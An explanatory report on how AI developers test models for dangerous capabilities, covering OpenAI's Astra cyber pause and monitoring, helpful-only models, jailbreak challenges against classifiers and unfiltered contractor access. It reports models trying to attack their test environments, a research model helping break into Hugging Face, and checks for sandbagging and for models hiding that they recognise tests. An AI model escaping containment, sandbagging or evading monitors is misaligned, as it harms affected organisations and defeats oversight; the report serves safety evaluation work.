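OpenAI was still investigating when tests of Astra produced a separate warning. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. Earlier models had reached only the level below, called High. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. At this level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, whatever the plans for release.

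OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence when it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security rules. It confirmed the Critical finding 25 days later, on September 1.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, described a broader slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments, tested them by attacking them, and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers used smaller runs to check the models' behavior and the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cyber risks.

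The new monitoring starts with simple detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, that it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the rule covers every use with tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

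OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a new step in which Astra models must pass tests of whether they behave as intended before they can be used internally. Models that pass go through a period of restricted use before more staff can use them as coding agents.

One of OpenAI's new tests used the hardest ExploitGym tasks and gave the model a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra was more capable at cyberattacks, so a capability score alone would have suggested that it was the riskier model. Still, OpenAI added to the system card on September 9 that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

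The company has since extended these requirements to training. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* acknowledged that models in development may not have finished their safety training. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that, by November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses involving tools and had concluded that isolated test environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

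### Whether a test before release comes too late

A rule that requires testing only before release would never have applied to OpenAI's research model, because the company had no plans to release it. But the model could run code, use shared services and eventually reach other companies. Any model has similar exposure once developers give it tools during training. Someone could also steal a dangerous checkpoint long before the developer has a finished product to test.

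Testing early also gives a company time to prepare safeguards. OpenAI needed almost four weeks between its first warning about Astra and the release, even though it already had safeguards for earlier models. If a company discovers a dangerous ability in the final week, when commercial pressure is greatest, it has to delay the release or accept weaker protection.

The incident suggests that testing before internal use is not enough. It occurred during a capability test, and some of the behavior behind it had developed in training, before the July tests began. The developer therefore has to decide how to isolate and monitor the model before it knows the test score. It can forecast the score from earlier snapshots, but it should prepare for the top of the forecast's error band and allow for a jump in capability during post-training.

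The most obvious objection to monitoring is that it uses computing power that could have gone to research. OpenAI also reported substantial engineering work and delays. A company that takes this on alone may fall behind its competitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's position was that its own guardrails prevent misbehavior that might call for such a pause. But eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed cases in which models accessed real organizations during tests. These cases suggest that the problem is not limited to OpenAI.

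Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each of 20 harmless snapshots has an independent 5% chance of triggering a warning, the chance of at least one false warning is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Requiring two warnings in a row reduces this to below 5%, but delays the response to a real danger by one snapshot. As a compromise, the developer can test more closely and tighten access after a single warning, and save a full pause for stronger evidence.

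The hardest objection to answer is that testing creates some of the risk. To find the most that a model can do, testers remove refusals and filters, give the model more time to reason than customers get, and set it extremely difficult tasks. All three conditions were present in July. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents with larger reasoning allowances were also more likely to join in. If each round of testing had a 1% chance of a serious escape, 20 rounds would have about an 18% chance of at least one.

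Developers can reduce that risk without distorting the test results. They have to turn off refusals and blocking filters, but they can keep isolation and monitoring on. They can also remove broken tasks and give the model a way to report that a task is impossible. Limiting the model's reasoning time is a less suitable option, because some dangerous abilities may appear only when it has a lot of time to reason.

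Skipping the early tests would not remove the danger either, because the first test would then involve a more capable model in an environment that had not been tested with a weaker one. Testing in steps gives staff a chance to find holes in the containment sooner, but this helps only if they respond to what they find. OpenAI had such a chance on June 27 and let the test continue. Under its new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

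## Testing a helpful-only model

Once a developer starts refusal training, a snapshot's score on a weapons test can fall just because the model declines more questions. A helpful-only model avoids this problem because it follows instructions like an assistant but has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, or has had the effects of that training removed. Testers use it to estimate what the finished model could do if its refusals failed. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the two versions match, and companies have published little evidence on this.

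### What makes a model helpful-only

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the helpful-only version as one that "does not include any safeguards". A base model has no safeguards either, but a helpful-only model can follow a plain request, use tools and keep working through a long task.

A jailbroken model is the released model with its refusals still in place, but an attacker has found a prompt that gets past them. The attacker may need a new prompt for the next question. "Pre-mitigation" is a looser term for a version that lacks some or all of its safeguards. It could mean a helpful-only model, an early checkpoint or the final weights with the filters off, so a developer who uses the term needs to explain which one it means.

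Anthropic's naming makes this easy to confuse. Fable and Mythos share the same weights. Fable has strict filters for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser filters and is for vetted users. Mythos still refuses malicious requests because refusal is trained into its weights, although Anthropic at one point describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards.

| Version | Trained to follow instructions | Trained to refuse | Filters |
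|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Little or not at all | No | None |
| Helpful-only model | Yes | No, or refusals removed | Usually off in tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Yes | Yes | Looser, for vetted users |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | Yes | Strict |
| Jailbroken released model | Yes | Yes, but a prompt gets past it | On, so the attack must pass them too |

### Why a developer may have to build one

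Developers often train refusals together with other skills, so there may be no checkpoint that has all the model's skills but lacks its refusals. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's reasoning models learn to think before they answer, and this reasoning also helps them follow its safety policies. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to give "safe-completions", the most helpful answers that the policy allows, instead of either answering or refusing. Asked about a technique that has both medical and military uses, the model may give a correct general outline and leave out the working details.

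With this kind of training, the model may never have all its skills without also having some restraint. Low scores also become harder to interpret. In the earlier invented example, dividing the released system's score by the share of questions it answered recovers the true 63%. But if the system answered every question, omitted the details that earn marks, and scored 20%, the same correction would leave the score at 20%, because its refusal rate would be zero.

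The developer can avoid this problem by building a separate version. One way is to go back to a shared checkpoint and repeat the post-training without the safety examples and rewards. This requires a second training run, and the two branches may learn somewhat different skills. Another way is to fine-tune a safety-trained snapshot until it complies, which takes less compute but may leave some refusals in place or damage other abilities.

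Expert testing takes weeks, so to finish before release, testers have to use a helpful-only version from an earlier point in training than the final model. Anthropic used earlier helpful-only snapshots for both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### The argument for removing refusals

The case for testing a helpful-only model is that refusals hide its abilities and safeguards can fail, so a developer should find out what the model can do without either.

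There is good evidence that refusals hide ability on some tests. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that refusals lowered scores in expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model; uplift trials, which measure how much the model improves people's work; and automated tests on known biological weapons. It did not find this problem in automated tests of designing and predicting biological sequences, and ran those on the final model.

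Influence campaigns are a clearer case. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that the fully trained Claude Opus 5 kept refusing to run one, so its ability was unknown. The helpful-only version complied but was well below the level needed to run a campaign on its own. In September the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called this inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the people being persuaded were simulated.

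Filters can also hide ability, even on harmless work. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators running a set of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. The system had flagged science questions as biology or cybersecurity and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, noted that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because cyber filters interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. In cases like these, testers only have to turn the filters off, but they need a helpful-only model when the refusals are part of the weights.

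The second premise, that safeguards can fail, is also well supported. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think that states were making this a priority, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. A helpful-only model approximates what a thief would have after training the refusals away. It may overstate what a jailbreak provides, since a prompt reworded to avoid a refusal can also produce a worse answer.

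Besides testing a helpful-only version, a developer can learn what a model can do without refusals by choosing a task that uses the same skills for a good purpose. Anthropic did this with the final version of Mythos 5. It paired biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a fictional engineered fungus. Two of the three pairs with general biologists outperformed all three pairs with plant disease specialists, which suggested that the model had made up for the missing expertise. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic considered the exercise the strongest sign from any single test that Mythos 5 might be near the company's higher biological threshold, the ability to stand in for scarce world-class experts. However, skill at defending crops is only indirect evidence of skill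 at making weapons.

A helpful-only test also matters less once a company has decided to treat the model as dangerous. OpenAI put GPT-5's main reasoning model in its High category for biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model belonged there. If the company will apply the safeguards anyway, proving that the model needs them changes little. The test is more useful for the next threshold up, which the company is still trying to show the model hasn't reached.

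### Whether the two versions are equally able

The argument assumes that the helpful-only version can do whatever the released model could do if it did not refuse. In a footnote, Anthropic says it did not compare the two versions of Mythos 5 but expected their dangerous abilities to be "broadly similar".

One result shows why the comparison matters. Anthropic gives models two long virology tasks and treats a score above 0.80 as notable. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on one task and 0.77 on the other, where the older Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers that skipped small steps the marking scheme gave credit for, rather than to lower ability. That may be right, but post-training tends to change how long and thorough a model's answers are, so the final Mythos 5 might have scored above 0.80 or further below it.

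Reports can also be unclear about which version produced a score. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the same two tasks. Anthropic's summary of its weapons and autonomy findings states that all the evaluations "in this section" were run on the final snapshot. But according to the methods pages, several scores on the tests most affected by refusals came from the earlier helpful-only version. Because one score is only 0.01 above the threshold, it would help to know which version produced it.

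The helpful-only version can be weaker than the released model because it may have missed the last weeks of reinforcement learning and may still refuse some requests. Anthropic saw the helpful-only versions of both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 occasionally refuse or underperform on a small share of biology tasks, though it did not think this affected its conclusions. It also warned that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 may have worse judgment. Red teamers found that the model gave overoptimistic plans, guessed at doses and yields, and dismissed real obstacles until someone challenged it. Experts tended to catch these errors, but people with less knowledge carried them forward. If the released model makes fewer such errors, a trial with the helpful-only version will underestimate how much it could help novices, the group covered by Anthropic's lower biological threshold.

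A helpful-only model can also do better than the released model would even with its refusals bypassed, because safety training may reduce a model's skill or teach it to hedge and leave out detail on subjects related to dangerous ones. The test then overestimates what the released model can do, which is a smaller problem than underestimating it when the aim is to rule out danger.

Expert ratings vary too much to show a modest gap in either direction. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two rated it as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0.

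A better check is to give both versions a large set of harmless questions that neither will refuse. Suppose the helpful-only version scores 70% on general biology and the release candidate scores 76%. In log-odds, the scale used earlier for forecasts, the gap is

ln(0.76 / 0.24) − ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 1.153 − 0.847 = 0.306

If the helpful-only version then scores 57% on the dangerous test, its log-odds are 0.282. Adding the gap gives 0.588, which converts back to 64%. With a threshold of 60%, the helpful-only version would pass as safe, but the release candidate, by this estimate, would not. The adjustment assumes that the gap is the same on dangerous questions as on harmless ones, which may be wrong if the late training concentrated on one subject. However, it takes little extra testing. If the two versions answered separate sets of questions, about 860 each would give an 80% chance of detecting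 a six-point gap. Fewer would probably be enough if both answered the same questions.

### Testing several versions and keeping the highest score

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic dealt with the mismatch by running its dangerous-capability tests on several safety-trained snapshots, several helpful-only snapshots and the release candidate. Some snapshots did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests, so no single version was the strongest. Anthropic counted the scores from every snapshot, and many of its published results come from whichever snapshot scored highest.

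Testing both helpful-only and safety-trained snapshots is a sensible way to rule out danger. If the helpful-only snapshot is weak in one area, a safety-trained snapshot may do better there, provided the test doesn't trigger refusals. The design can't help when every safety-trained snapshot refuses and every helpful-only snapshot is less capable than the final model.

Taking the highest score also inflates the result somewhat, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose six snapshots each have a true success rate of 60% on a 200-question test. If their errors are independent, the best of the six will score about 64% on average. The real effect would be smaller, because similar models tend to miss the same questions. An overestimate of a few points does no harm when the result is well below the threshold, but it can mislead anyone comparing two models if the developer tested six snapshots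 of one and two of the other.

Anthropic has kept the broad approach for later models. It tests several snapshots during training, then bases its final judgment on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. For Mythos 5.1, it divided the tests by subject and used the helpful-only version mainly where refusals were a problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the newest models are again one model with two sets of safeguards. Having more scores doesn't settle how to use them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the new model had not reached the higher biological threshold, but complained that the company had not made clear what score would have counted as reaching it.

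Having several versions also helps testers look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. According to the Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic took 1,000 test transcripts from the final model, a helpful-only snapshot and two partly trained snapshots. Another Claude model graded them for signs of refusal, deliberate mistakes and low effort. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic examined 500 helpful-only transcripts from biology tests and 300 transcripts of the ordinary model from cyber tests. None scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. The strangest transcript, from the helpful-only model, contained a broken command followed by gibberish.

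These checks would catch a model that openly discussed underperforming, but they are weaker against one that gave no sign of it. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that an early snapshot sometimes internally represented a situation as a test without saying so. A stronger check would compare the scores of the helpful-only and safety-trained versions on tasks that both attempt, and look for a drop limited to dangerous subjects.

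### Which developers do this

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared how seven developers tested their models for dangerous capabilities. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had tested a helpful-only version. The institute found no mention of a helpful-only version from Google DeepMind or Meta, and no dangerous-capability tests at all from DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI.

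The Future of Life Institute later compared eight developers, covering models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It listed helpful-only variants among Anthropic's methods for biology tests. It also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had run their final safety tests on the same version they released. Testing the released version is a good way to learn how the product behaves, but it does not replace a helpful-only test.

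Both comparisons rely on what companies publish, so a developer may have tested a helpful-only version without mentioning it. The comparisons also predate more than a year of model releases. OpenAI was still removing refusals for some tests in 2026, including the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### What a helpful-only test misses

A helpful-only model will attempt dangerous tasks, but nobody has trained it to do them well. In the invented example, the helpful-only version scored 63% and a copy fine-tuned for the task scored 70%. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, has argued that companies should test the most capable version of a model, which would include versions trained for the dangerous task. In its first comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reported doing this.

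Adler's argument is strongest where an attacker could do the same training, because the weights are public, the company sells fine-tuning, or a thief might take the model. If none of those applies, the helpful-only score is closer to the real danger, and training a special version would mostly add cost and create a more dangerous model to guard. But a company that cites weight theft as a reason for removing refusals can't consistently assume that the thief won't train the model. A helpful-only test is therefore too weak on its own to support a claim that a stolen model would be harmless.

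The test also gives no information about how well the safeguards work, so developers need separate results with the safeguards on.

Results from the helpful-only version carry over to the released model much better for capabilities than for behavior. Testers cannot use the helpful-only version to learn how the released model tends to behave, because training that teaches a model to refuse may also affect whether it lies, cheats on a task or goes beyond its instructions. The released model may therefore behave better or worse than the helpful-only version.

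### The risk of keeping one

To run these tests, a company has to make and store a model that will help with almost anything, and let people use it. For Mythos 5.1, outside specialists, non-experts and a group of Anthropic's own science fellows took part in the red teaming, generally using a helpful-only version with web search and research tools. The fellows' assignment was to design an agent capable of mass harm. Anthropic also gives some outside evaluators versions without harmlessness training.

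How much danger this adds depends on what a thief can access. Someone who steals the released weights can probably train the refusals away, so a helpful-only copy would save them time and skilled work but add little else. The extra risk is greater from someone who can't take the weights but gets hold of a tester's login, because they could get answers from the helpful-only model just by asking, without the refusals and filters they would face with the released model.

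The company can reduce the risk by limiting logins, recording every session and alerting staff to suspicious requests without blocking the answers. When the model has tools, the company also needs to isolate and monitor it, safeguards that failed in OpenAI's July tests. Deleting the helpful-only version after release would remove the target, but the company would have to rebuild that version before repeating the tests with better prompts and tools.

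## Testing the system as released

To find out how often the safeguards fail, the developer has to test the deployed system, not just the release candidate's weights. Two products with the same weights can respond differently to the same request because they have different filters, system prompts or rules about who can log in.

In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It did better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. Testing the model alone would have made claude.ai look a little worse than it was.

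The deployed system may include a second model, such as the Opus model that takes over when Fable's filters block a request. paddo noted that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. Testing only Fable's weights would have missed those weaknesses.

### Whether the safeguards work together

Testing each safeguard separately doesn't show how well they work together. Suppose a certain kind of attack gets past a model's refusals 10% of the time and past its filters 5% of the time. If the two fail independently, the attack gets past both 0.5% of the time. But if every attempt that gets past the filters also gets past the refusals, the figure is 5%. The developer can find out which figure is closer only by testing with both safeguards switched on.

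Account checks matter because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, someone with 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once. If the company closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. If the same person can open ten accounts, it rises to about 63%. Tests don't measure this part of the defense if the company lets testers attack the system without ever closing their accounts.

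Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) shows how a company can test these defenses. Anthropic assumed that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a chemical or biological weapon, so it focused on universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a subject. Its main defense was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones.

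In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get past an early version of the classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, four succeeded on all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33.

Anthropic also measured how much help got through, by grading the answers for correct details, such as temperatures and types of protocol, and comparing them with answers from a helpful-only model. The jailbroken answers that passed averaged 4.8 points across the eight questions, and the helpful-only answers averaged 7.0. The helpful-only model did better on seven of the eight. But attackers moved on as soon as they had a passing answer, so some could probably have obtained more detail.

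Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers in the challenge were not the ones it deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat. Tests of safeguards, like tests of models, can therefore apply to an earlier version than the one released. Anthropic also had staff and outside partners attack the release candidate system. Those tests and its bug bounty program found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic said it had fixes for.

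Focusing on universal jailbreaks assumes that attackers need sustained help. Anthropic said its protection was weaker if a little guidance would be enough. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary from August 2026, Mowshowitz thought this was likely for some attackers, since a group stuck on one step might need only one good answer. If that's right, the 339 people who got past the first question matter more than the four who finished. Mowshowitz also observed that the UK AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, so whether a test finds any may depend on who does the testing.

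A safeguards test should include harmless requests too, because otherwise a system that blocks everything would get a perfect score. After launching Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests, and checked that it still generally caught harmful ones. Earlier safeguards results would not apply to the new classifier, but earlier ability scores would still apply to the model if its weights stayed the same.

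### From "did not help" to "cannot help"

It is tempting to conclude from a good safeguards result that the model is harmless. The argument has two premises:

1. The released system did not help the tester do something dangerous.
2. If the model were able to help, the released system would have helped.

The conclusion that the model cannot help requires both premises, and the second is false because developers add safeguards to stop capable models from helping.

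A calculation shows how little the tester learns. Suppose the tester starts out thinking that the model is equally likely to be able or unable to help with a dangerous task. If it is able, the safeguards still block a plain request nine times in ten. After one request brings no help, the chance that the model is able becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

So one failure by the released system lowers the tester's estimate that the model has the capability from 50% to only 47%. If a helpful-only model with the capability would succeed nine times in ten, one failure would lower the estimate to 9%. Repeating the request to the released system adds little evidence if the same filter blocks it each time.

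If the released system gives real help with a weapon, then some model in the system can provide that help, and the safeguards have failed.

### The case for reporting both results

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues argued that companies should publish results both without safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and with them ("post-mitigation"). Post-mitigation results give only a minimum for the remaining risk, because nobody can try every attack.

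A review of company reports found few that gave results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI's report on o1, its first reasoning model, gave detailed results of both kinds. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude but did not report how often it still refused, or any results with safeguards. Google reported results only for the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5. Meta described some cybersecurity tests of its Llama models as "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing.

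A company with both results can be in one of four positions, and Bowen and colleagues recommend a different response to each. In the table, ability is the result without safeguards, and compliance is how often the safeguarded system goes along with dangerous requests.

| Ability | Compliance | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release is likely to be safe, even with public weights |
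| Low | High | Release may be safe, but build better safeguards before the next, more capable model |
| High | Low | Offer restricted access only, keep the weights secure, and hold back customer fine-tuning until its safeguards are highly reliable |
| High | High | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

With only one result, the company couldn't tell which of two rows it was in. For example, if it knew only that compliance was low, it couldn't tell whether publishing the weights would be harmless or disastrous.

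To show how this would work, they tested four models that were current at the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated ability with WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be relevant to weapons. The questions are mild enough that the released models almost never refused them. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what someone building a weapon might ask. They kept the 39 requests that a safety filter flagged as unsafe and scored the responses with another automated grader.

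OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70 to 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with about 50% of the dangerous requests, and the other three models complied with 10 to 15%. The two OpenAI models had similar knowledge but very different compliance, and a report on ability alone would not have shown that difference.

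Bowen and colleagues then set limits of 60% for ability and 20% for compliance. GPT-4o fell into the worst group, o1 into the group for restricted access, and the Claude and Gemini models into the safest group. With an ability limit of 80%, all four models would count as low in ability, and GPT-4o's compliance would be a concern mainly in its successors. In a July 2025 summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, they called the limits arbitrary and said the exercise was not a formal safety evaluation.

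There is some support for using multiple-choice scores as a substitute measure. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned openly available Llama 3 models to stop refusing, refusals fell sharply but the scores held steady, so the scores seem to reflect knowledge that refusals leave intact. But choosing the right answer from a list is very different from guiding someone through a synthesis, and they treat the score as a lower bound on ability. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, so their suggestion that the Claude and Gemini models might be safe even if their weights were public is the weakest part of the exercise.

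The compliance figures are also rough. A rate of 10 to 15% on 39 requests means that a model complied with four to six of them. If it complied with five, its true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 27%, a range that includes the 20% limit. GPT-4o's 50% is clearly above that limit. The tests did not include a serious attempt to break the safeguards, although the paper recommends that companies make one.

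One good result is enough to support either an inability argument or a control argument, but Bowen and colleagues argue that tests should also help companies and governments plan. A weak model's refusals give some indication of whether the same methods will protect a stronger one, and an ability score shows what harm the model could do if its safeguards fail.

The reply is more convincing for capable models than for weak ones. If a developer has good evidence that its model lacks a dangerous capability, it could reasonably settle for a quick check of the safeguards, especially if it plans to rebuild them for the next model. A developer that relies on safeguards also needs the results of the capability test, because they determine how strong the safeguards have to be.

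### One set of weights under different safeguards

Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so the distinction between model and system is unusually clear in their case. Even Fable 5.1's stricter filters let everyone search source code for security flaws.

Access to Mythos comes in more than one form. At the September launch, researchers could apply to have the biology restrictions relaxed through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and a similar program for cybersecurity was due "in the near future". Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs, ran on Mythos 5.1 and was open to every Claude Enterprise customer, so those customers could benefit from Mythos's ability to find flaws without direct access to the model. By the release of version 5.2 in November, Anthropic was taking applications for both verification programs.

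A single ability test can cover all of these products as long as their weights are identical. Anthropic generally uses Mythos to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable to show what the public will experience. In November, METR (2026) published an outside evaluation of an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, which it judged a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Mythos was a sensible version to test for ability at AI research, but the evaluation gives no information about Fable's filters.

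Each product needs its own safeguards test. Fable's should mainly check whether a stranger can get past the filters, and Mythos's whether the wrong person can get or take over an account. In 2025 Anthropic described checking by hand whether an organization was legitimate, followed its policies and had good information security before exempting it from the classifiers. It also paid outside firms to watch for leaked login keys. A direct test would have someone apply with a false identity, or give testers a login key that looks stolen and measure how long the company takes to notice.

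Some findings carry over from one product to another more easily. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June 2026, it inferred that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model was the same. That inference is reasonable for behavior that comes from the weights, but safeguards can complicate it. According to the changelog of the June system card, Anthropic later changed Fable 5's safeguards on developing frontier language models, then removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards.

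If a developer instead makes its restricted version by training the weights further, the versions are different models, and each needs an ability test too.

### When the filters are off

Even if a product's filters do very well in testing, the result applies only to traffic that goes through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a large gap in filter coverage that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chatted with models and rated their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

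The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious conversations, so the company's reviewers never received them. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

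After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attack tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the attack-test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence that the gap did little harm, though it depends on Sonnet 5 having recognized the dangerous conversations.

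A separate failure on the same platforms let a few contractors obtain a key and use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and shut it off within 90 minutes.

Anthropic published the results of its public challenge in the same month that the larger gap opened. Those results may be accurate, but they don't apply to the contractors, who had no classifiers to defeat. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider the feedback platforms. The company has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low, and now thinks similar gaps it doesn't know about are more likely. Mowshowitz also concluded that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may instead have found a way around them.

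A few people with unfiltered access to a model can pose more risk than many people with filtered access. Suppose 1,000 customers want to misuse a model, and each has a 0.1% chance of getting sustained help despite the filters. On average, one will succeed. If two contractors want the same thing and each has a 90% chance because they face no filters, they add 1.8 successes on average. Improving the public filters would not reduce the risk from the contractors. Before testing the safeguards, the developer therefore needs a list of everyone who can reach the model and which safeguards apply to each person.

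### Whether only the released product matters

A developer might argue that only the product's score counts, because the public gets the product and not the bare model. This is largely right for ordinary customers. A very capable model with strong safeguards may do less harm than a mediocre one with none.

Actual misuse also provides some evidence. In a September 2026 report on cases from December 2025 through August 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that attackers had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and reported no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. Anthropic credits safeguards on Fable and Mythos with greatly reducing the models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks. But Fable was available for less than three months of that period, attackers may have preferred models they already knew, and a company can report only the misuse it detects.

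The objection fails because people other than customers also use the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that cybersecurity evaluators and some early-access partners work without the safeguards on the released models. The company was also building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A test of the released product would also have missed the contractors' unfiltered access and the OpenAI research model that helped break into Hugging Face.

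Even when assessing the risk from customers, a developer has to know what the model can provide when its safeguards fail before it can decide what failure rate to accept. If one determined attacker in a thousand gets past the safeguards, that may be tolerable when the answer is little better than a web search, but it would not be if the answer could help start a pandemic.

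## Fine-tuning by users and open-weight release

Customers fine-tune models for their own purposes, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can train it further, including to give it a dangerous ability. Testing the released version gives little information about these new versions. A developer can estimate the risk by making a dangerous version under controlled conditions and measuring what it can do. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models. Meta released an open model the following month without running this kind of test.

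### Fine-tuning through a service and fine-tuning downloaded weights

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights. The customer uploads examples, the company runs the training, and the fine-tuned copy stays on the company's computers. The company can screen the examples, test the copy before the customer uses it, keep its filters running, and close the customer's account if it finds misuse.

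A company that lets customers fine-tune its model needs to test each fine-tuned copy as well as screen the training examples. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* cites 2023 work by Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data look harmless, so screening alone could miss the problem. Experts can't examine every customer's copy, but the company can run an automated set of dangerous requests on each one.

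With open weights, the developer has none of these controls. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company could not add safeguards or revoke access after release. A developer can still forbid harmful uses in a license or usage policy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that only 21% had such a policy. It also points out that developers of open models often have no practical way to detect or stop misuse. People who modify a model may have legal duties too, but these won't deter someone planning a serious crime.

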